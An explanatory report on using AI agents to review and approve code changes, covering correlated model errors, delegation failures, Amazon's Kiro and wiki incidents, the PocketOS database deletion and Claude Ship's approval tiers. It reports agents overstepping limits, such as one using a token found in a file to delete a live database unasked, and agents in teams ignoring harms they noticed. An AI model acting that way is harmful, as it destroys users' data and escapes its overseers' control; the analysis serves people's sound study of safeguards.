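Voting among three of the AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement seems to come from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of the failures. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because when two of the three programs make it, they outvote the one that doesn't. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

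### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Measurements outside programming suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that pairs two highly accurate models as reviewers may therefore get a less independent check than it hoped for.

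Researchers often express the effect of correlated errors as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't predict another's, and 1 means the judges always err together.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%, and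 on two similar tests the best model clearly beat the vote. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, and the people often disagreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their average correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison of six leading models, pairs from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's models.

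Weaker models made more distinctive errors. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller open model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more mistakes, so adding them raised the panel's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

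None of these studies measured code review, but their correlations allow a rough estimate of how often two AI reviewers would miss the same fault. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the faults and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). Two AI reviewers that each miss 28.1%, as Opus 5 did, would both miss 8% of the faults if their misses were independent, and 16% to 19% with correlations of 0.42 to 0.56. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 and a human reviewer both missed a similar share, 17.9%, even though the human reviewers caught only half the bugs. A less capable reviewer can therefore be as useful as a second strong one if its misses are different enough.

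### Differences that matter

For deployment errors, a second AI's independence probably depends most on whether it sees different evidence from the first. Suppose the release process adds a source map to a package after the merge. Two AI reviewers that read only the diff will both miss the file, whichever companies made them, because it isn't in the diff. For the same reason, they will both miss a server that never received the new code or a command sent to the wrong environment. Nobody seems to have measured how often two reviewers both miss faults like these, but this conclusion doesn't depend on such a measurement.

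Running the code also provides new evidence. Opus 5 caught the yt-dlp and GitExtensions bugs this way, and other models missed both. The expected result still has to come from somewhere other than the code under review.

Changing the context a reviewer sees can remove a shared source of error. In Selenium, a misleading comment and description led every model to approve the faulty condition, so adding a third or fourth model did not help. One untested approach is to hide the description and comments from one reviewer, ask it to write down what the code does, and compare its answer with the stated intention.

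Giving reviewers different instructions takes little effort. For example, one reviewer could look for crashes and another for changes in what customers pay. GPT-5.6 sol did better when told to be comprehensive, so instructions can affect what a model reports. That doesn't show that two prompts would give independent reviews, and the weak results from sub-agents, which also divide up the work, are a reason for caution.

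Using a different model as the second reviewer gives some protection, but less than it appears to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared between their answers to open-ended prompts. Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou argue for comparing whole configurations, including each system's instructions, memory and tools, although their experiment varied only the models. A team choosing a second reviewer could test the candidates on its own past bugs and pick the one that catches the most bugs the first reviewer missed, which may not be the one with the highest overall score.

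A person can differ from an AI in all these ways at once. The shop's manager may know that the £40 offer was meant to include orders of exactly £40, even if nobody wrote that down. But people working separately can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and a person who starts from the AI's review, as in Tufano's experiment, is hardly independent of it.

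## What changes when a check is delegated to an AI instead of written into a procedure?

When a fault gets past a check written into a procedure, the team can start by asking whether someone performed the step. If the team has delegated the check to an AI that runs on every change, the check was nearly always performed, so the team learns more by asking what it told the AI to look for, what material it supplied and whether anyone examined the AI's verdict.

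In the process-based error model, a failure comes from a missing, weak or skipped step in a procedure, while in the delegation-based model it comes from how someone handed over a task. "Delegation-based" is a descriptive label, not an established theory, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams that think this way prevent more errors.

### Steps, barriers and blame

The process-based model draws heavily on the work of James Reason, the psychologist who distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes. *It is time to talk about people* explains his contrast between the person approach, which blames whoever was closest to an error, and the system approach, which considers everything that contributed to it. According to *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, blame separates an error from its circumstances, making it hard to find error traps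 like Cloudflare's command.

Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each a barrier with holes in it. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* divides the holes into active failures, which are errors by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as bad management decisions or flawed designs. At Knight, the technician's omission was an active failure and the reused switch was a latent one.

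AI reviewers that read the same diff tend to miss the same faults, so a fault gets past all of them more often than it would if their misses were independent. An estimate that assumes independent misses is therefore too optimistic.

Many software companies apply the system approach through blameless incident reviews. Staff reconstruct what happened, what each person knew at the time and why their actions seemed sensible. Nobody is punished for an honest account, because people who feared punishment would hide details that the team needs. Boris Cherny's statement that no individual was at fault for the Claude Code leak belongs to this tradition.

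A review usually ends with a list of repairs. The best ones remove the opportunity for error, as Cloudflare did by moving the task to a tool that requires the user to specify an environment. But the easiest repair to agree on is often another checklist step or another person's signature. A signature helps only if the person signing can see the fault, and long checklists are unreliable. If a person performs each manual step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a 20-step release goes entirely to plan 82% of the time, and a 40-step release only 67%.

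### Five places where a handover can fail

Suppose a release manager asks an AI to check a package that mistakenly includes a source map. The table shows five ways the handover could fail.

| Part of the handover | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager asks whether the release "looks fine" and doesn't mention private files |
| Context | The AI gets the diff but no list of the files in the package |
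| Permissions | The AI can't open the package, or it has a password that also lets it publish and delete packages |
| Checking of the result | The AI reports no problems, and nobody asks which files it examined |
| Responsibility | The manager assumes that the programmers looked at the package, and they assume that the manager did |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is the most formal treatment of such handovers. It describes delegation as dividing up work and also transferring authority and responsibility, which requires some basis for trust. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is a proposal, not an experiment, and much of it concerns future markets in which AI agents bid for tasks, but some of its ideas also apply to a single release check.

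Delegating a check to an AI introduces an authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience that makes people communicate badly. Senior people may give vague instructions because they overestimate what their juniors know, and juniors may not voice their doubts. Similarly, a manager who writes "check this release" assumes that the AI knows what the company regards as private. The AI may look only for bugs without clarifying what else to check, since models tend to follow instructions without challenging them.

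Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. For current models, they argue, this covers any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A misunderstanding can therefore pass from one agent to the next without any of them challenging it. For example, one agent might ask another to confirm that the package matches the build. If the build created the source map, the second agent can truthfully say yes.

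One proposed remedy for results that are hard to check is to divide a task into smaller ones until someone can verify each outcome precisely, and only then delegate them. No one can precisely verify the answer to "Is this release safe?", but a script can confirm the answer to "Which files in this package weren't in the last one?", although the team may then not need an AI for that part. Some important questions never become easy to verify, such as whether a comment reveals a business secret. For those, the team has to either trust the AI's answer or have a person check it.

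Responsibility and permission also need separate treatment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a framework in which ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a permission that expires at a set time and that the framework can revoke sooner. A release AI might have permission to read one package for an hour, but the release manager would still be responsible for the package the next day.

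### Cherny's argument for going faster

After Claude Code's source leaked, Cherny argued that the better response was to find ways to go faster, through more automation and with Claude checking the results, rather than to add process.

The argument for delegating a check to an AI is strong if the alternative is another manual step. By Cherny's account, the leak involved a manual step, and an extra manual check could fail in the same way. It would also slow every release. Teams that release less often tend to put more changes into each release, and agents in CRBugBench were less likely to find a bug in a larger diff. An AI can examine every package at any hour without getting bored, and AI reviewers are improving quickly.

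One of Cherny's two measures, automating a manual step, means writing the procedure as code, like the seven-line script that compares a package with an approved list. This is still a procedure, but it no longer depends on a person remembering it. The other measure, having Claude check the results, is delegation. The strongest objection applies only to delegation, because it may replace a missed step with a verdict that no one examines.

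Suppose a person finds every stray file when they check a package, but forgets to check 5 releases in 100. An AI checks all 100, but would overlook a stray file in 5 of them. Both let through the same share of stray files. The log shows which five releases the person skipped, so a colleague can go back and inspect them. The AI's log shows 100 completed checks, with no sign of which five would have missed a stray file.

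This example makes people look more careful than they are, since they also tick boxes without looking. But AI reviewers can do something similar, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it approved some patches at low effort without reasoning first. A team can make such verdicts easier to examine by requiring the AI to list the files it opened. A program can then compare that list with the contents of the package.

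Fortune (2026) reports Cherny's claim that Anthropic's system, in which a team of Claude agents reviews code, catches "pretty much every bug", and comments that "pretty much" is a significant qualification. Even the best reviewer in CRBugBench fell well short of that. Anthropic's system may well do better on its own code, but Cherny's claim is about bugs in code and is little evidence of how the system would do on packages.

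Speed also helps little once a leak is public. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects, and publishing a package is one such task.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to examine their costs was disrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

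Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

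The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon's public reply calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident was confined to an internal system, but Amazon hasn't explained the discrepancy.

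Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. That explains how the deletion was possible but not why it happened. Few engineers would delete a live environment to fix a fault in it, so a company can often give them broad permissions and rely on their judgement. The same permissions may be too broad for an agent.

Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a typical repair under the process-based model. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. What the peer approves matters even more. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning and the agent deletes something in the afternoon, the colleague never reviews the deletion. Peer review would have been much more likely to prevent this outage if it had applied to the deletion itself.

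### Advice from an outdated wiki

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon's briefing note for a meeting on the outages described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times article reposted by SoylentNews. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

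Amazon disputed the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error have a wider effect than it should have.

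That process-based explanation is reasonable, and a smaller blast radius would limit the harm from bad advice of any origin. But the explanation leaves out how the advice passed from the AI to the engineer. The AI had outdated context, and the engineer apparently acted on its answer without checking it against the live system. Engineers also followed outdated wikis before they had AI, but a person who opens the page may notice that it is four years old or describes a server the company no longer has. The engineer doesn't see these clues if the AI passes on only its conclusion. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which should help if someone keeps it current.

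An AI reviewer that consults the same kind of documents has the same weakness. If a written procedure names an old environment, the AI may approve a wrong command because it follows the procedure and object to the correct one.

### Did Amazon require senior engineers to sign off?

The Financial Times article also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. It attributed this to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who had called staff to the meeting. Other outlets repeated the rule as fact, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

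Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. But Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Treadwell wrote about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a senior-approval rule and Amazon dropped or narrowed it. The episode isn't good evidence that Amazon requires senior sign-off, and it provides no evidence that such a rule works.

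The reported rule would have been a weak defence against the wiki incident. It would apply only if the engineer described the change as AI-assisted, and someone who asked an AI a question and then did the work by hand might not think of it that way. The senior engineer would also have to know that the wiki was out of date, which the diff might not reveal. Experienced engineers sometimes know such things, so the rule could have helped, but requiring engineers to name the source of the instructions for every such change would be more direct.

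Senior engineers also have limited time. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to people who oversee AI agents. They consider it crucial to learn how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and too many errors. If AI lets junior engineers produce twice as many changes, a sign-off rule makes the same number of senior engineers read twice as much. Tired reviewers are more likely to accept a machine's work without looking for faults.

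### A token that could delete everything

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds. Rental firms using PocketOS lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

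Railway, which hosted the database, published its own report on the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a token (a password for programs) in a file on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits it wasn't obvious which kind to choose. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said his company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

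Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway later recovered all the data.

The deletion was mainly a failure of permissions, because a narrower token would have made it impossible, while a better instruction only might have prevented it. PocketOS had not chosen to give the agent this power. The token was in a file the agent could read, so teams need to treat every credential an agent can reach as a permission they have granted.

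The process-based model also fits, because one route to deletion lacked a safeguard that the other had. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, which also protects against human slips. Abdelwahab argues that agents need more protection than people, because a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This is too generous to people, since Knight's engineers made their outage worse while trying to repair it, and Cloudflare's left out the environment name a second time.

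A team can more easily avoid the risk of an AI deleting a database if it uses the AI only to check human work. The AI has to read the package, the configuration and perhaps the logs, but it rarely has to change them, so read-only access is usually enough. That access prevents the AI from deleting anything, though it can still miss a fault.

### Who is responsible for the check?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little power to prevent it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology. A release engineer who has to approve 50 AI-checked packages a day, without time to open any of them, would be in this position.

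Amazon's insistence on "user error, not AI error" isn't a clear example of this. The engineer who used Kiro had real control over how to use it, and Amazon also blamed its own access settings and changed its safeguards. In the wiki incident, Amazon blamed its systems for the scale of the harm. Still, "user error" poorly describes an event in which an agent chose the destructive action, because it distracts from what the agent could do and what information it had.

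Amazon has since revised its guideline for engineers to put the outcome ahead of the choice of tools, as Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the guideline as putting results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses. In February, the Financial Times had reported a target for 80% of Amazon's developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The new guideline may reduce the pressure to delegate to AI for its own sake, but holding engineers responsible for outcomes is fair only if they have the time and access to check them.

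Teams of AI agents can have the opposite problem, in which nobody takes responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, on the same software tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but could not do both.

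Programs from teams of agents generally caught fewer cases than those from a single agent. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will work by testing a single agent.

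Agents in the sepsis teams less often ran the complete program on real data than single agents did, discovered that it was missing patients, or tried to fix the problem when they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three steps. They call this diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, even when it saw a harm that a single agent would have tried to correct. A release could fail in the same way if one agent reviewed the code, another wrote the build settings and a third prepared the package, but none opened the finished product.

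Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, a team with both scored 32 points higher than the ordinary team.

These results need some caution because a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, so the score partly measures which of two conflicting goals the agents preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap on the recommender task. The agents all ran on Claude models, and they were building software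 rather than checking a person's release.

Even so, a team that divides a release check among several agents has good reason to make one of them responsible for testing the finished package. A named person should be responsible for that agent, with the authority to stop the release and enough time to look at what the agent examined. Without both, the person is in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

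## When can a change go live without a human reading it?

A team can reasonably let a change go live unread if it can undo the change completely, a fault would reach few users, and someone would notice it soon. Monperrus argued in June 2026 for going much further and letting AI agents approve most changes.

### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus takes four purposes of review from Bacchelli and Bird's research: finding defects, keeping a common style, spreading knowledge, and keeping colleagues aware of code changes. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply than people. Human approval of AI-written code gives false assurance, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than reviewers can spare. Reviewers also lack the time to keep pace as AI multiplies the number of changes. Developers at large companies already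 spend 10–15% of their time on review, and Monperrus thinks this is no longer worthwhile for routine changes.

Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, as mentioned, and also for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. That last group could include a lot of ordinary work, such as a change that depends on the online shop's unwritten rule for an order of exactly £40.

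The paper presents no new experiment, and its evidence on finding defects is too weak to support its conclusion. It relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known problems in Python projects and the best resolve more than 80%. But writing a repair that passes a project's tests is a different skill from noticing a fault in someone else's change. Newer measurements of review itself are more favourable to AI than the older studies Monperrus cites, though the best reviewer in CRBugBench still missed over a quarter of the known bugs. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes per change in that benchmark, and repeated reviews by one model found additional bugs.

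Agents handle style well, since ordinary formatting tools already do much of that work. How well they keep engineers informed about the code is harder to judge. Monperrus would have agents write explanations on demand. The team that makes Claude Code already does this, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an engineering report that Anthropic published in October 2026. Nobody on the team has a complete mental model of the code, and the team sees no need for one. An explanation written on demand can tell an engineer what the code does, but not what its author wanted if nobody recorded it. Engineers may also have little time to read it during an outage.

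There is decent evidence that much human review is shallow. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported in March that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reports that the share of Anthropic's changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. However, Anthropic sells the reviewer, and a change without comments may simply have been a good one. Shallow review is not inevitable, either. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, engineers reviewed code labelled as AI-written just as thoroughly as other code.

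An AI's approval can also give false assurance, especially if the same model wrote the code. The blogger paddo (2026) makes this objection in *Claude Reviewing Claude* to Anthropic's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs can't establish a general rate, and a second review by Claude might also have found some of those bugs. Still, the logs suggest that one clean review is weak evidence that a change is safe. Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree before a change is approved, but this helps less than it seems to if the agents tend to miss the same faults.

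Human reviewers have fallen behind coding agents at some companies but not others. In *Code review bottlenecks*, John Wang (2026), co-founder of the software company Assembled, reports that its median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. Assembled then built an AI that approves low-risk changes. But Trellis (2026) reports that its output rose by 55% and its review comments by only about 19%, while reviewers requested about as many changes per pull request as before. This may be because the code was good or because busy reviewers looked less closely.

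Anthropic's main shared repository is an extreme case. Anthropic says merges there grew from about 2,500 a day to more than 30,000. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day. That volume is a good reason to choose which changes people read, but it doesn't show that the unread ones are safe. A company can also ask its agents to produce fewer changes.

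### What a human reading is worth

A rough calculation shows where Monperrus's cost argument works. In the earlier example, where 2% of changes contain a serious fault, about 0.6% of the changes the AI passes still contain one. In CRBugBench, people had caught about 36% of the bugs Opus 5 missed. At that rate, someone who reads every change the AI passes will catch one serious fault in about 440 changes. If reading each change takes £20 of that person's time, each fault caught costs the team about £9,000.

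That price rises to about £22,000 if human reviewers actually catch only a fifth of all bugs, instead of the half built into CRBugBench. It rises further if they read carelessly because the AI has already approved the change.

So having a human read a change is worth the money when a fault in it would do more than about £9,000 of harm on average. A fault that charges customers twice could easily do that much, but a wrong sentence on a help page won't. Monperrus is probably right about the help page, but we can't extend the argument to "the vast majority" of changes without knowing how much harm their faults would do.

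Yang, He and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, reached a much more cautious conclusion, that only narrow, low-consequence changes are ready to go live without a human reading them. They disagree with Monperrus mainly about changes that fall between the simplest and the riskiest. Monperrus counts small features, bug fixes, updates to outside libraries and refactoring as routine. But agents in CRBugBench were less likely to find a bug in a change that was itself a bug fix, and SecPRBench didn't test changes that only updated libraries. For ordinary product code, the evidence currently favors the cautious view.

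### Claude Ship, step by step

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a set of agents that can take a GitHub pull request from submission to approval. A developer can start them with `/ship`, or an administrator can turn them on for a whole repository.

Code Review, which was already generally available, runs first. Its agents compare the change with the rest of the code from several perspectives, try to disprove their own findings, and post the ones they can't disprove. Teams choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review.

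PR Steward, which is in beta, then deals with the findings, failed tests, merge conflicts and colleagues' comments. After each set of edits, it posts a note of what it changed and how to undo it. A developer can stop it by writing `@claude stop`, and it can't approve or merge anything. Osmani (2026) describes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* how an agent on the Claude Code team commonly does this work while the author is busy elsewhere. The author may therefore not have read the final version either, unless they look again before the merge.

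Claude Approvals, also in beta, decides whether a change can go live without a human reading it. It follows a plain-language policy that the team writes and stores in a file with the code. It becomes active once that file is on the repository's default branch, the main version of the code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and send others to a person. According to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, teams can also decide whether the author of a change counts as one of its human approvers. If the author does count, a rule requiring one human approval doesn't guarantee that someone else will review the change.

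GitHub can merge a pull request without a person touching it if the team has switched on automatic merging and its policy allows it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), which cites the product's documentation.

Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. Similarly, every GitHub Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, even where Copilot isn't allowed to approve it. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

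Anthropic's example of Ship at work is a small documentation change. A customer had misread a page about which usage data an administrator's key could retrieve. A product manager asked Claude about it in a chat, and Claude opened a pull request that corrected the page. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed the change, and it merged that evening. If the documentation reviewer was a person, then a human read even this small change before it merged.

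Ship stops at the merge, so a team that uses it still has to build, package, configure and release the software. No step in the process would by itself have caught the source map in Claude Code's package.

### Fifty rounds in one night

Anthropic's internal process is stricter than a bare installation of Ship. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), the October engineering report, the stated aim is to minimise human review time without raising reverts or incidents. A revert undoes a change after the merge. The team sorts changes into risk tiers, classes of changes that must all pass the same checks and approvals. @IT gives the details:

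| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that a flag keeps switched off | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, plus sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

An AI classifier reads each change and assigns it a tier that determines whether a person must review it. A second classifier can send a change to a human reviewer even when its tier doesn't require one, and changes to certain parts of the code always need human review. Any unresolved finding from the AI reviewers blocks the merge. The programmer Simon Willison likewise reports that people still review critical changes to Claude Code, while the team increasingly relies on AI for the product's "outer layers".

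The same engineering report describes a change to an internal command-line tool that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review and repair overnight. When engineers traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% had been there at the first review, so the reviewer was finding a few more old faults each time. The rest presumably came from the repairs.

This counts against treating one AI review as an approval, because many faults would have remained if the process had stopped after the first round, even if the author had fixed what it found. More rounds aren't an easy solution, because each fix is new code that also needs checking, and coding agents tend to act on even trivial comments.

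After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Those numbers would improve if the reviewer found more faults at the start, but also if it reported fewer faults later, so the team tracks recall alongside the number of rounds.

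InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a circuit breaker, which the team doesn't have yet, that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. The engineers want it in place before they let more changes merge without human approval. Other teams could sensibly follow the same order.

### Twice as many changes, a fifth more reverts

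Anthropic reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If it merged exactly twice as many in September and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, to 3%, it would have reverted 60, a fifth more than in June.

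More generally, if merges grow by a factor *m* and the share reverted falls by a fraction *d*, the number of reverts changes by a factor of *m*(1 − *d*). At *m* = 2, the share has to fall by half to keep the number of reverts the same. Given the "more than", the actual result could be better or worse than 60. A fifth more reverts may well be acceptable for twice as many changes, but users encounter each fault no matter how many good changes went out with it.

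The share of merges reverted can also fall without the software getting safer. If the team had split every pull request in two, and each fault had ended up in one of the halves, merges would have doubled and the share reverted would have halved, but the number of faults would have stayed the same. Nothing suggests this happened, but agents make it easy to submit many small changes, and these two figures can't rule it out.

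Reverts also undercount faults. The team can switch off a faulty feature with its flag or correct it in a later change without reverting anything. A leaked source map wouldn't appear in the figure.

There was also no comparison group. The team was changing how it used AI over these months, and the models that wrote and reviewed its code may have improved. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, offers a loose comparison. On Honeycomb's busiest weekdays, merges rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI began writing most of its new code, and incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. Anthropic's falling share looks better, although incidents and reverts are different measures.

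Anthropic's two figures combine changes that nobody approved with changes that one or two people approved. They are consistent with unread changes being very safe, but also with human approval of the risky changes preventing most errors.

### Four changes at the online shop

A team can set its own tiers by asking whether it could undo a change, how many people a fault would affect, and how soon it would become visible. The table applies these questions to four changes at the shop. All four must still pass the automated tests and the AI review.

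| Change | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Would a fault be visible? | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the returns address on a help page | Yes, in minutes | The few customers who read it | Fairly soon, through complaints | None |
| Move the £40 delivery threshold into a setting | Yes, with some refunds | Customers whose orders come to exactly £40 | Barely | One |
| Combine two address columns in the database and delete the originals | Not fully | Every customer | Perhaps only weeks later | Two |
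| Let the AI approve changes to the checkout | The edit, yes, but not the harm from what it lets through | Every later change to the checkout | No | Two |

A change to a customer help page can go live without a human reading it, but a human should read changes to text that engineers follow during a release or that an AI follows during a review. An engineer at Amazon followed advice from an outdated wiki, and AI reviewers take guidance from text files stored with the code. Calling the low-risk tier "documentation" is therefore risky, because the name covers both kinds of text.

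The change to the delivery threshold looks just as harmless, and the team could reverse it with one click, but a mistake in it would be hard to notice. If "at least" has become "more than", orders still go through, and the affected customers mostly pay for delivery without complaint. A staged rollout would expose fewer people to the fault but probably wouldn't reveal it. One person should therefore read the change, preferably someone who knows what the offer was meant to be. By contrast, customers can't see a new gift-wrapping option behind a flag until someone switches it on, so the team could merge that code unread and require approval to turn on the flag. The team would need to set up that approval separately, because switching a flag may not create a pull request.

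A database migration, which changes how a live system stores its data, is the clearest case for human review. Returning to the old version of the program doesn't bring back a deleted column. Restoring a backup does, but it loses every order placed since the backup was made. Releasing the change to 1% of customers first doesn't help if all customers share one database. The team can lower the risk by splitting the migration into two steps. It first adds a new column that combines the old ones and leaves the old ones unchanged, which is easy to undo and needs one approval. A month later, it deletes the old columns, which needs two approvals.

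An edit to the approval policy may be a single line of plain English, so an AI or a rule that judged changes by their size or file type would probably put it in the lowest review tier. But that edit determines who reads every later change. It is also the obvious target for anyone who wants to get a bad change through.

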